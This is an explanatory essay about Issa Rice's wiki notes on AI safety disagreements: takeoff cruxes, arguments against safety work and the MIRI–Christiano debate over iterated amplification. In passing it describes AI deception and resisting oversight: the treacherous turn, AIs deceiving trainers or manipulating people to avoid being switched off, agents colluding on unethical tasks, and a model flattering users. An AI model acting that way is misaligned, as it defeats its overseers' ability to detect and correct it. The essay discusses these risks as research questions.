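# Issa Rice's wiki of notes on AI safety arguments and disagreements

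## What the wiki is, who keeps it and how it is organized

Issawiki is the personal wiki of Issa Rice, an independent researcher who builds public reference sites, several of them about AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. In much of the wiki, Rice analyzes disagreements among AI safety researchers, looking for the premises each side depends on and for evidence that might change either side's mind. Much of the rest is about flashcards and learning mathematics. The pages on AI are working notes. Most are undated, many are unfinished, and nearly all require the reader to already know the field's vocabulary and people.

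Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that humans do. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, and researchers have long argued over how fast and how sudden it will be. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about a larger dispute. For example, two people who disagree about whether AI will end in disaster may find that their real disagreement is over whether it will improve in sudden jumps, and that they would agree about the rest if they settled this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that for years studied the mathematical foundations of agents, hoping to make powerful AI easier to align.

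Rice tends to call people by their first names. "Eliezer" is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and expects one AI project to leap far ahead of the others. "Paul" is Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, who expects AI to change the world a good deal before any such leap. Robin Hanson is an economist who debated Yudkowsky at length and doubts that a single project could outgrow the rest of the world. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, questioned Yudkowsky in a series of conversations in 2021. The series also includes a transcript by Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), in which Yudkowsky responds live to Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds* and the two then debate it. Issawiki has a page for the series, "Late 2021 MIRI conversations".

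### Rice's other projects

AI Watch, a website that tracks the people, organizations and research agendas in AI safety, is the project that best shows how Rice works. In *Portfolio of Issa Rice*, Rice gives three reasons for building it. First, people kept saying that the world had "only around 60 AI safety researchers" without providing a list, and Rice reasoned that so few people should be easy to list. Second, Rice was deciding whether to go into AI safety and wanted a detailed picture of the field first, including how many people were trying to enter it. Third, the popularity of a yearly review of the safety literature suggested that other people wanted the field tracked too. Rice later extended the same database and code to organizations outside AI safety, under the name Org Watch.

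Rice started the Cause Prioritization Wiki as a college freshman, with guidance from Vipul Naik, who created the Donations List Website, a database of gifts by foundations and private donors. Cause prioritization means comparing problems by how much good extra work on each would do. Some organizations did this internally and published little of it, and Rice wanted a group of people to do it in public and show all their reasoning. Few people contributed. Rice admits that the wiki has made less progress than hoped, partly because school and other projects took up time.

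Naik has also paid Rice for research and programming. *Contract work related to topic Data for Vipul Naik*, one page of a public record of such payments, lists four tasks by Rice. Rice earned $300 in July 2017 for about five and a half working days of coding on the Donations List Website, $22.50 in 2020 for a three-hour look at page views on the how-to site wikiHow, and $81.60 in March 2025 for two small jobs on nutrition data. The page covers only data work, so the sums are a poor guide to the size of the collaboration. Rice also wrote Wikipedia articles on global health for Naik, and pages on self-study for a wiki about learning that Naik hosts.

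Rice also hosts the Timelines Wiki, which has chronologies of subjects from global health to technology start-ups. Rice wrote a small fraction of them and estimates that Sebastian Sanchez wrote the majority. Rice's own include timelines of MIRI, AI safety and the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. Rice recommends writing a timeline as a first step into any confusing topic. The writer can collect events in any order and still end up with them in sequence. Rice once answered a question about the Center's history using the finished timeline and a few internet searches.

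These sites mostly record what other people have done, given or published, and Rice uses Issawiki to think about it. In the portfolio, Rice gives the wiki one line under AI safety, describing it as a personal wiki that holds "a bunch of scattered thoughts", and another under learning, saying that two of its categories have the most recent thinking on that subject.

Rice also keeps notes on a wiki about machine learning. *User:IssaRice* lists well over a hundred pages there, most of them on mathematical topics such as linear algebra, computability and probability distributions. Six subpages deal with AI safety, including a history of Christiano's views and a page of "stupid questions". Rice keeps material there until a more specialized wiki exists for it, and directs readers to Issawiki for "even more wiki pages", described as "not about math". That description is true only in the narrow sense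 that Issawiki contains few theorems, since it has a great many pages on how to learn them.

### What the pages are

Rice likes to organize material in lists. Twenty titles in *All pages*, Issawiki's alphabetical index, begin with "List of". These pages list technical alignment agendas, thought experiments in AI safety, critiques of iterated amplification (Christiano's proposal to train each AI under the oversight of a team built from earlier aligned AIs) and breakthroughs that AGI might plausibly need. Another lists arguments against working on AI safety, and another lists AI safety projects that Rice could take on. The longest list relevant here covers disagreements in the field. A smaller group of pages makes side-by-side comparisons, including a table that compares five takeoff scenarios on the same four questions.

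The pages that each name one argument are more unusual. Six have titles ending in "argument for AI timelines"; a timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. One of the six rests on extrapolation, one on hardware and one on Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of an event from how often it has happened so far. Three more titles name arguments against AI safety work, including the "Doomer argument" and the "Pascal's mugging argument". The second refers to a thought experiment in which someone uses a tiny chance of an enormous payoff to extract money from a victim. Because each argument has its own page, Rice can link to it from every debate in which it turns up, and a reader can weigh it without first taking a side.

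The researchers Christiano, Hanson and Ngo also have pages, as do Carl Shulman and Jessica Taylor, who have both written on AI risk. So do several people from the other half of the wiki: Piotr Wozniak, who created the early flashcard program SuperMemo; Andy Matuschak and Michael Nielsen, who design and write about tools for learning; and Jonathan Blow, who designed the puzzle game *Braid*. The game has its own page, and there is another called "Braid for math".

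Another group of pages is about working in AI safety. Many of their titles are complete claims, mostly complaints, such as "Newcomers in AI safety are silent about their struggles". In other titles, Rice claims that the field "lacks a space to ask stupid or ballsy questions", that its training pipeline "does not teach how to start having novel thoughts", and that a mass shift of people into technical safety research "is suspicious". Rice writes as someone who has tried to find a way into the field, which fits the account of why AI Watch exists. These claims are one person's observations, and nothing in the titles suggests a survey or other systematic evidence behind them.

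A large share of the pages in the index are about spaced repetition, a way of remembering things by reviewing them at growing intervals, usually with a flashcard program. Rice uses one called Anki. Twenty-four titles begin with the word "Spaced" alone, and dozens more deal with card design, review habits and the teaching of mathematics. Issawiki's *Spaced proof review routine*, for example, describes how Rice reviews proofs. Rice does a proof once on paper, then decides whether it is interesting enough to keep. If it is, Rice puts the whole proof on an Anki card, because a card with only part of it adds friction at the next review. If Rice had to look up the solution, the failed attempt goes on the card too. Rice developed the method to understand proofs deeply and keep that understanding, and according to a separate page, it "is not about memorizing proofs".

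Both halves of the wiki include pages that correct something Rice thinks people get wrong, such as "Spaced repetition is not about memorization" and "AI safety is not a community". The index also lists pages on unrelated topics, such as "Setting up Windows" and "Credit card research 2021".

That last title and the page on the MIRI conversations are also among the few clues to the wiki's age. Rice must have been adding pages in 2021, and at least one at the very end of that year or later. The text of most of the AI pages doesn't show so definitely when they were written.

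### Several titles, one page

Some titles in the index are redirects, which have no page of their own and lead to another page. Clicking "Slow takeoff", for example, opens Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff*, with a small line under the heading showing where the link came from. Redirects let one page cover the family of views that writers variously call "continuous", "slow", "soft" and "gradual" takeoff, on which AI passes through many useful intermediate stages without one sudden jump.

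The index seems to have other groups of titles like this. "Paul", "Paul Christiano" and "Paul christiano" are listed in a row. The index also has both "HRAD" and "Highly reliable agent designs", the name of MIRI's former line of research on the mathematics of agents, as well as "DSA", short for decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one project or AI to dominate the rest of the world. If these are redirects, as seems likely, Rice can type a first name or an abbreviation in the middle of a sentence and have it work as a link, and the number of titles overstates the number of pages.

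### Notes left in the text

Rice publishes notes without tidying them up first. In the second line of Issawiki's *List of disagreements in AI safety*, Rice names the source of many entries, wonders whether more posts like it exist, and adds "find them". Much of the page is in lower case. Under a question about how simple human intelligence is, Rice writes "idk if there are disagreements or if anything is even known". The only text under the heading "Value specification" is "e.g. value learning". The page ends with eleven links that Rice has yet to go through and, according to the note above them, left there while "cleaning out chrome tabs".

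The takeoff table in Issawiki's *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* is similar. According to a bracketed note, the row for the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo "needs to be split" because he has more than one scenario in mind. Several cells read "No?", and one of them, on the views of the engineer Eric Drexler, adds "I think he says something weird". Below the table, Rice asks how Hanson's position differs from Christiano's and does not know the answer. This is a substantial gap, because the table gives the two men separate rows.

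Rice sometimes changes course within a paragraph. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* starts from Yudkowsky's reading of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Rice then asks whether the program's strength jumped even between DeepMind's internal attempts, and how good the second-best attempt was. The question is marked "lw question", presumably meaning it was intended for LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. A few lines later, Rice realizes that the answer would not change the mind of Hanson, who regards Go as too narrow a skill to be strong evidence, but adds that "others like paul might care?" The six LessWrong questions listed under AI safety in Rice's portfolio do not include this one.

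Because the notes are unfinished, it is hard to tell Rice's abandoned guesses from settled opinions, or whether Rice included a quotation out of agreement or only to file it. The gaps are also informative. Rice had read both Hanson and Christiano closely but could not say how they differed, a difficulty that a finished essay would have smoothed over.

### Who has used it

The clearest example of the wiki being used is Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR), a project to turn the debates about AI risk into a computer model. The model is a network of hypotheses and cruxes, connected to show how each affects the probability of various disasters. Rice was a collaborator and co-wrote the part on what analogies can teach about intelligence, which credits Issawiki for some of its reading. It takes links on human culture and history from the page "Science argument". It takes links on the human brain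 from "Missing gear for intelligence", about a small final change that makes ability jump, and "Secret sauce for intelligence", about a big final insight that yields general intelligence. One of the links from those two pages leads to a question Rice had posted on LessWrong about the size of source code compared with the size of a trained model.

This is real use, but not independent, since Rice was a co-author. There is very little evidence that anyone else used the wiki. No known post by a writer unconnected with Rice cites an Issawiki page on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum (its companion site for technical work) or the Effective Altruism Forum. People who look something up in a stranger's notes seldom cite them, so the wiki may well have had readers who never mentioned it.

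References to Rice's other sites are easier to find in other people's work, but they shouldn't be counted as references to this wiki. For instance, Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography has an entry for Rice (2018), *List of discussions between Paul Christiano and Wei Dai* (Dai is another longtime participant in these debates), but that page belongs to the Cause Prioritization Wiki. Links to Rice's web domain are also weak evidence that people cite the wiki, because Rice hosts stripped-down readers for LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum there, and a link may lead to somebody else's post. Issawiki itself links to forum posts through these readers.

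## How the wiki breaks down disagreements about AI risk

Issawiki's *List of disagreements in AI safety* has a section for each of the questions Rice thought should most affect what people do: when AGI will arrive, how likely it is to end in disaster, what takeoff will look like, and which lines of research are promising. Answering the top-level questions in a section should settle its main question, and answering the questions one level down should settle those. A reader can work down from a broad question, such as whether AI will end badly, to one narrow enough to study.

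Rice also describes, but doesn't use, an arrangement that would drop the upper levels and keep only the innermost questions, the cruxes, as the smallest set whose answers determine the answers to all the others. This list would be shorter, but readers could no longer see what each question is for. Making it would also require already knowing which questions are innermost, and Rice was still collecting them.

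### Whether people will catch failures in time

In the section on the probability of doom, Rice asks whether people can correct mistakes as they come up when they deploy AI systems. Related questions in the section are whether small failures will come before a fatal one, whether failures will be easy to notice, and how easily people could build an aligned AGI if they can tell that theirs are misaligned and the world hasn't ended yet. Correction requires an early failure that people survive, somebody who recognizes it, and the ability to build something better, so doubting any one of these is enough to be pessimistic about correction.

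The answer to one question can also affect the answer to another. Rice lists the "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win. Such an AI would provide no small failures to learn from, and nothing would look wrong until late, so anyone who thinks this likely should be pessimistic about both early warnings and detection. A gradual takeoff doesn't remove the worry. Rice links to a scenario in which AI improves continuously and the failure still isn't obvious until the end.

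Small failures have come first, at least in a weak sense, so the answer to Rice's question as worded is yes. In February 2024 Google took Gemini's image generator offline after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues cite this episode in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) as a sign that companies do care about present harms. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users too much. But users could see both faults, and both companies had a commercial reason to act quickly, so neither case is much evidence about failures that an AI conceals or that nobody loses money by ignoring.

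Christiano is more optimistic than Yudkowsky about gradual progress, but he doubts that it will be enough to solve alignment. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he grants that people usually solve technical problems by trying things and fixing what fails. In the rest of the passage, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum essay *AI Risk Intro 2*, he argues that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late.

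### Repeated questions and disputed words

Several items appear in more than one section. Rice lists the "intelligibility of intelligence", roughly whether intelligence rests on principles simple enough for people to understand, under timelines, doom and MIRI's mathematical research on agents. The cost of running the first AGI and the comparison between humans and chimpanzees both appear under timelines and takeoff. One answer therefore affects several conclusions, but because Rice wrote the list as a tree, a reader who changes their mind about an item in one section has to remember to change it in the others. An item that recurs is a good candidate for a crux, so counting repeats would have been an easy way to start the shorter list that Rice decided against.

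Rice credits David Manheim, a researcher who works on modeling AI risk, with suggesting that some or most of the disputes are confusions over definitions rather than real disagreements, as when two people mean different things by "transformative AI".

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025, revised September 2026) offers a partial test. The researchers used language models to extract the arguments that guests on the Lex Fridman podcast made about AI, then compared the optimistic arguments with the pessimistic ones. They call a disagreement a "root" if it doesn't depend on any other, which is close to what Rice means by a crux. On existential risk, 40.1% of the roots were about cause and effect, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about present facts and 11.1% about values. The remaining 4% or so were about definitions.

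That counts against the claim that most disagreements are verbal. It is weaker evidence about Rice's list, because most podcast guests are not alignment researchers. Koçak and colleagues also excluded the 18% of pairs whose conclusions didn't contradict each other, and people talking past each other would tend to fall in that group.

One of their examples looks a lot like Rice's questions about correcting failures. Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer, thinks people overstate the risk. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. The analysis traces the dispute to whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether a world full of well-behaved AIs could recover from a bad one's failures, and whether the long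 history of countermeasures to new technology applies to a risk that allows no second chance. Four further disagreements depend on the first.

Definitions do matter for another question on the list, whether current machine learning techniques will scale to AGI. The techniques that count as "current" change each year, and Rice's page has no date. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) defines AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Of the 111 AI experts surveyed, 27% agreed that existing machine learning paradigms can produce it. On a five-point scale of agreement, safety researchers averaged 3.57 and academics 2.40. Only about one in ten of the people invited replied, and about ten of the respondents were safety researchers.

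The survey also reflects opinion from early 2025. AI has since become much better at mathematics and science, the abilities in Field's definition, using methods developed directly from those the experts had in mind. This makes the doubters' position harder to defend but doesn't quite settle the question, because developers have also changed how they train models, and a determined skeptic could call the newer methods a different paradigm.

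### Few examples and private intuitions

Rice finds many of these debates frustrating because they rely on so few concrete examples. Rice can think of only humans and chimpanzees, AlphaGo, and a couple of others. The debates are about future systems and the nature of intelligence, and anyone who understood intelligence well enough to settle them could already build AGI. The remaining disagreement is often a difference in intuition. Rice has no access to Yudkowsky's or Christiano's brain, and could think of no way to make progress except to learn a great many technical fields.

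This led Rice to post a question on LessWrong, *What are some exercises for building generating intuitions*. The post starts from Yudkowsky's list of reasons two thoughtful people might still disagree after a first exchange. The reasons include specialist knowledge, intuitions that are hard to put into words, patterns learned from experience, and self-deception. Rice sets aside the least charitable ones and supposes that some mixture of innate intuition and life experience led Yudkowsky and Christiano to different views. Other people can acquire some of that experience, so Rice asks which textbooks, papers and historical cases to study, and wants answers as specific as possible. If the difference is entirely innate, Rice would settle for a way to find out "which side I am on".

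Rice had already read many of the exchanges between the two men and felt that reading more no longer helped. Another idea was to study theoretical computer science, to learn the habit of looking for both solutions and fundamental obstacles to them. The best suggestion in the thread is to read the debates for the metaphors people use in "reference class tennis", where each side keeps proposing a different past case as the right comparison. This takes little effort, can be done with old transcripts, and can show where two intuitions differ, though not which one is right.

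Lauro Langosco's later proposal, *An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* (2023), is closer to what Rice wanted, although it wasn't a reply to Rice. The reader proposes a way to make AI safe, looks for a critical flaw in it, and repeats the process. This gives the reader real practice, but the reader also decides what counts as a critical flaw, so Yudkowsky and Christiano could both do the exercise for a month and end up disagreeing more.

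### A model of linked questions

Modeling Transformative AI Risk, the project Rice collaborated on, addressed the problem of repeated questions. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), its summary report, describes a model that extends an earlier diagram of cruxes by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. If a question matters in two places, the team can put a linked copy in the second place so that both always have the same answer, which isn't possible with bullet points on a wiki.

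Arrows connect the questions, and each arrow means that one answer is evidence about another, whether or not it is a cause. For example, in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, a post by the team about one part of the model, an arrow runs from the date of AGI to the number of breakthroughs remaining. The date doesn't cause the number, but if AGI is coming soon, few breakthroughs probably remain.

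The post also shows how hard it is to make a vague question precise. To estimate how many breakthroughs remain, the team counted three major paradigms in AI's history and perhaps ten times as many decent-sized advances. It then defined "few" as at most two new paradigms and nine breakthroughs, and "intermediate" as three to nine paradigms and 10 to 100 breakthroughs. If current deep learning needs only minor improvements and somewhat more computing power, the number is zero. In the model, fewer remaining breakthroughs mean that the last one is a bigger step, which makes a sudden jump more likely, and with it a single leading project. The team admitted that it hadn't settled what a "fundamental breakthrough" is, so the warning about definitions from Manheim, who helped lead the project, applies here too.

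The team planned to collect probabilities from experts, let users substitute their own, and run many random simulations to estimate the chance of each kind of catastrophe. By 2022 it had software that could take such estimates, but not a finished forecast. The estimates are also useful only to people who accept the arrows in the model, because changing a probability can't add a path to disaster that the model leaves out. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, describes both the structure of the scenarios and the values of key quantities as still disputed. Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, presents a system that extracts probabilistic models from written text. This could save the months of reading that the original project needed, but the models would reproduce any disagreements among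 the writers.

### Thirteen arguments against the work

Rice's *List of arguments against working on AI safety* is simpler. It names thirteen arguments in no obvious order and usually gives each a sentence or two. Most become clearer beside the premise they deny:

| Premise in the case for AI safety work | Arguments that deny it |
|---|---|
| Powerful AI will arrive and change the world quickly | AGI skepticism; perpetual slow growth |
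| It will be dangerous unless people make a special effort | Safety by default; non-deployment of dangerous AI systems; objective morality; AI will solve everything |
| The harm would be grave enough to deserve priority | Short-term altruist; AI won't kill everyone |
| More work would improve the odds enough to be worthwhile | Doomer; Pascal's mugging; unintended consequences; crowded field |
| Nothing else deserves the effort more | Opportunity cost |

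The objective morality argument is that any sufficiently intelligent being will discover the true morality, so if an AI acts against human values, the humans were wrong to hold them. The non-deployment argument is that people could build dangerous AI but wouldn't, and that safe systems are about as easy to build. A short-term altruist thinks that the distant future doesn't matter much, or that nobody knows how to affect it. This position is much weaker if AGI could arrive within the lifetime of people alive today. Rice doesn't explain "AI will solve everything", so its place in the table is a guess.

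Rice thinks that only the opportunity cost argument is "not totally weak". Rice finds it plausible that a more important cause exists but has none in mind, and plans to keep reading fairly widely in case one turns up. The page's possible reasons to work on something else include another risk that is more likely or nearer, long AI timelines, and an important cause that nobody has discovered yet. Another is that safety work may be unproductive until there are advanced AI systems to test it on. This reason is weaker now that researchers have such systems.

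Someone who makes the opportunity cost argument has to grant that AI safety has real value and claim that something else has more. Otherwise it isn't a separate argument, because anyone who rejects AI safety as a top priority thinks something else ranks higher. For example, a person who believes AGI is impossible would also say that the effort should go elsewhere, but their whole reason would be that AGI is impossible.

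Rice is right about this one but judges the other twelve too quickly. People who make the unintended consequences argument also accept that AI safety is important. They claim that advocacy may draw people into making AI more powerful, make people in the field look like crackpots, or worsen the race to build AGI. These causal claims could well be true, and Rice gives no reason for calling them weak.

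### Published lists of objections

Rice cites Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) but dislikes how it is organized. The paper sorts 35 named objections into six categories: priorities, technical issues, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. Rice complains that many of the objections are very similar and that most belong under "safety by default". This is a fair criticism of the technical category, which lists "We can always just turn it off" and "AI can be just a tool" separately. It is less fair to "Something else is more important", which is Rice's own opportunity cost argument. The bias category sorts arguments partly by people's supposed motives, which is a problem because a biased person can still be right.

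Field took the survey's groups of statements from the same taxonomy, and the results partly support both sides. Experts who agreed that AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to agree that people can always turn them off, which suggests that Rice is right to see one outlook behind both. But putting both statements under one heading would hide a difference among safety researchers, who almost unanimously rejected the claim that people can always turn AIs off (averaging 1.29 out of 5) and were much more divided on whether AIs will be mere tools (averaging 2.57).

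Swoboda and colleagues cover only three arguments, but they write out the premises of each and test them. The first is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. Rice has no entry for this, although it is close to both opportunity cost and unintended consequences. Its defenders claim, for instance, that the talk attracts investment and leads politicians to legislate for the future. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each supposed effect is happening, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. They find the argument largely unsupported but allow that some trade-offs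 may exist.

The second argument is that AI can threaten humanity only through human failings such as recklessness, which people have good reason to address anyway. Swoboda and colleagues reply with a case in which separate researchers each do something harmless and the results combine into something dangerous. A defender can call the lack of coordination a human failing too. But by that standard every harm from any technology comes from human failings, and the claim no longer helps anyone decide what to do about AI.

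The third argument is that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI, beginning with the choice not to build it. This combines Rice's non-deployment argument with a form of safety by default, and again raises the question of whether people will correct failures in time. Swoboda and colleagues take the chances before superintelligence more seriously than those after it, when the AI could manipulate people and find resources without their help. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, once asked whether humans wouldn't notice an AI driving them extinct and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning that AI could be an existential risk, mainly because of how people might use it.

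## How the wiki compares the views of MIRI, Christiano and Ngo

Issawiki's *MIRI vs Paul research agenda hypotheses* is Rice's clearest attempt to find exactly where two sides disagree. Rice breaks MIRI's case for its research into four premises and Christiano's case for his into three hopes. Rice then tries to match each of four objections that Yudkowsky raised to Christiano's plan with the hope it would defeat.

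### MIRI's premises

The premises come from an account of the motives for MIRI's mathematical work by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher there, published by the time of MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017). In this account, consequentialist reasoning means choosing actions by predicting their results. It counts as good if it is about as good as a person's, which is enough to make plans that take years, predict what other people will do and work out how to write a program. A pivotal act is an action that ends the danger from other AI projects, for instance by preventing anyone else from building a dangerous AGI.

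Taylor also distinguishes a system's top-level reasoning, which its designers understand, from reasoning in its subsystems, which they don't. For example, AlphaGo's designers understood how it searched through possible moves, but not how its neural network evaluated them.

In plain words, the four premises are:

- M.1: The first AIs able to perform a pivotal act will be good consequentialist reasoners.
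- M.2: Ordinary AI development won't put that reasoning at the top level, where designers would understand it.
- M.3: Consequentialist reasoning in a subsystem will probably come with a more or less random goal, which won't match human interests.
- M.4: An AI that has such a goal and can perform a pivotal act will cause a catastrophe.

Taylor's original argument had five steps, two of them conclusions. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who had discussed the argument with Taylor, noticed that the final conclusion introduced a new assumption, that misaligned goals in such an AI lead to catastrophe. Rice dropped the conclusions and made the assumption a premise. This is an improvement, because anyone who rejects the argument now has to say which of four claims is false. Cotton-Barratt was most skeptical of M.1. He thought the first AIs capable of a pivotal act might reason about consequences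 only within certain domains, as AlphaGo does with Go.

Rice thinks that Christiano rejects M.3, and guesses that people who expect AI to be safe by default also reject it, since they expect top-level reasoning to stay dominant. That guess misplaces the disagreement, because someone who expects designers to keep understanding the reasoning that matters rejects M.2.

It isn't clear that Christiano rejects M.3 either. According to Taylor, Christiano and MIRI agree that minds found by brute-force search will have values very different from human ones. Christiano can accept M.3 as a description of careless development and still hope to train AI in a way that avoids the problem.

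### Christiano's hopes and Yudkowsky's objections

In iterated amplification, a person first oversees the training of a weak AI. Once the AI is roughly as capable as the person, the person uses several copies of it as assistants, and together they can judge an AI's work better than the person could alone. The team then trains a slightly smarter AI, and copies of that AI join the next team. Christiano models this on AlphaGo. Searching ahead finds better moves than the neural network does by itself, so developers train the network to predict the results of the search, and the improved network makes the next search stronger.

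The plan rests on three hopes:

- P.1: If the overseer is smarter than the AI in training, it is safe to train the AI to satisfy the overseer's judgment.
- P.2: An AI can learn from very infrequent feedback, so the overseer can be slow and expensive.
- P.3: A team of aligned AIs can be smarter than any of its members and still be aligned.

Rice takes Yudkowsky's objections from a summary by Rohin Shah, another safety researcher. One of the objections involves reinforcement learning, which means training an AI by rewarding it for good results.

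| Yudkowsky's objection | The hope it attacks, according to Rice |
|---|---|
| E.1: Aligned agents working together don't necessarily behave in an aligned way | P.3, the part about staying aligned |
| E.2: A team may never become very capable; how could agents who understand arithmetic invent an advanced optimization method? | P.3, the part about being smarter |
| E.3: Exact imitation of a human would avoid the problems of reinforcement learning, but it is harder than building superintelligence, and any imperfection brings the problems back | Possibly none |
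| E.4: The neural networks doing the imitation may work against their trainers, and weeding out the bad ones would take millions of samples each | P.2 |

Rice concludes that most of the objections are directed at one of the hopes. But no objection matches P.1, and one objection matches none of the hopes.

### Where the matching goes wrong

The leftover objection corresponds to the unmatched hope. This is easier to see in the original exchange, Yudkowsky (2018), *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which includes Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky objects that trainers using reinforcement learning can check whether an AI's work does what they asked, but not whether it also does something else. His example is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and also manipulates the computer's memory to send cell phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person wouldn't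 add anything like that.

Christiano agrees that exact imitation is implausible and says his plan doesn't need it, so Rice guessed correctly about his aims. But Christiano then needs another way to deal with the hidden extras. He proposes a smarter overseer that can see into the AI's thinking, and techniques for finding situations where the AI would behave badly. That makes E.3 an objection to P.1, the hope that a smarter overseer's judgment is safe to train on. If Yudkowsky could show that either part was impossible, Christiano writes, "I'll be largely convinced that I'm doomed."

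Rice also separates E.1 and E.2 too neatly, treating one as a matter of alignment and the other as a matter of ability, when in the original they form a dilemma. Yudkowsky imagines agents who each work for one day, start out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. He asks how a team of them could invent the optimization method without carrying out a larger program that none of them understands. If the agents understand what the team is doing, it is hard to see how the team could become much smarter than they are, but if they don't, their good intentions have no effect on what it does.

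Christiano grants that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. But he argues that misalignment results from particular kinds of optimization, and that a team can become more capable without them. He thought experiments on simple tasks could show whether difficult thinking breaks into pieces this way.

The AlphaGo comparison also supports Christiano's proposal less than it first seems to. Yudkowsky points out that AlphaGo can't drift away from trying to win, because the rules of Go determine who won. There are no such rules for determining whether a team of AIs has given good advice on a hard question.

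Matching E.4 with P.2 is reasonable, since Yudkowsky's calculation arrives at about 14 million samples, each of which is a person thinking for a day. But the calculation assumes a scheme in which a million AIs check one another. Christiano replies that he had offered this scheme only as one possible approach and had since become pessimistic about it. He also thinks a clever method would need only a handful of samples for each bad AI. His reply addresses much of the concern about human time, but not the worry that an AI might deliberately deceive its trainers, which is again a problem for P.1.

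Rice also says that the hope in P.3 contradicts the premise in M.3 because, if MIRI is right, the team will eventually acquire a random goal. But M.3 is about reasoning that designers don't understand. If people can follow how the team reaches its answers, M.3 doesn't apply to the team, and both claims can be true. They conflict only if the team's reasoning becomes as opaque as a neural network's, which Yudkowsky expects.

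Later evidence bears mainly on P.3. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn that AI agents can complete unethical or illegal tasks together even when each has had alignment training. This supports E.1, but not as an objection to Christiano's plan in particular, since he had already accepted the general point.

Christiano has also conceded, in a reply to a reader who asked *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?*, that there are probably limits to how capable the method can make an AI. Those limits led him to a related method, imitative generalization, which he says doesn't handle every case either. Rice's page includes none of this and presents the plan as it stood in 2018.

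### Whether good reasoning has a simple theory

If ordinary development leaves the important reasoning in subsystems that nobody understands, one remedy is to work out the principles of good reasoning and build an AI from them. This was the purpose of MIRI's highly reliable agent design, or HRAD. Its topics included decision theory and logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning probabilities to facts that an agent could in principle deduce but hasn't had time to. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, didn't believe that building a powerful AI required such a theory, and said he would be less worried if it did.

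Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the funder Open Philanthropy, was unconvinced. He and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for HRAD. They ended up with a simple argument that people who don't understand how an AI should reason will make mistakes in designing it, and that even small mistakes could be catastrophic. Dewey agreed with much of this, but he knew of no real AI system made safer by a complete mathematical description of this kind. He also noted that few AI researchers supported the work.

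He gave about a 20% chance that mature HRAD research would significantly help if little other alignment research took place. He lowered this to about 10% because he expected other research, especially on AIs that learn to reason from people, to provide much of the same benefit.

In 2018 Ngo proposed the name "realism about rationality" for what divides the two sides. He described it as a mindset in which reasoning and intelligence are "more like momentum than like fitness". Physicists can define momentum exactly and use it in simple laws, whereas fitness in evolutionary biology is useful but messy, and nobody expects an equally exact theory of it. Abram Demski of MIRI replied that he saw rationality as closer to fitness, and that his view didn't depend much on the answer because biologists find fitness important anyway. If people at MIRI can agree with Ngo on this and still want to do the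 research, realism about rationality isn't their crux.

Rice tried to find a better one in a LessWrong post that describes three possible cases for HRAD. Researchers might only need to become less confused about reasoning, and even an imprecise theory would help with that. They might need a theory precise enough to build an agent from scratch. Or they might want a theory that predicts the behavior of any agent, including one that somebody else trained. Rice doubted that people at MIRI had this last aim, but one commenter replied that it was the main goal of their own work.

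Rice then combines the cases into a logical formula, under which HRAD deserves top priority if direct work on aligning machine learning is unpromising and at least one of the three cases holds. A critic can therefore rebut the argument without discussing theories of rationality, by showing that the direct work is promising enough. Much of Dewey's skepticism was of this kind, and so was Christiano's. Rice and Manheim later developed the post into a paper, *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2022), which presents four arguments for HRAD.

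Issawiki's *Something like realism about rationality* is a rougher attempt at the same problem. Rice concludes there that Ngo doubts an exact theory exists, while Shah thinks that having one wouldn't help. But this doesn't fit Shah's argument as Rice gives it on the same page, which is that an imprecise theory can't guide anything two or more steps removed from it, that real AGI will be at least that far removed, and that theories of rationality will always be imprecise. In the last step, Shah doubts that an exact theory is possible, so Shah is closer to Ngo than Rice concludes. In the LessWrong post, Rice does list Shah among those who reject the exact theory.

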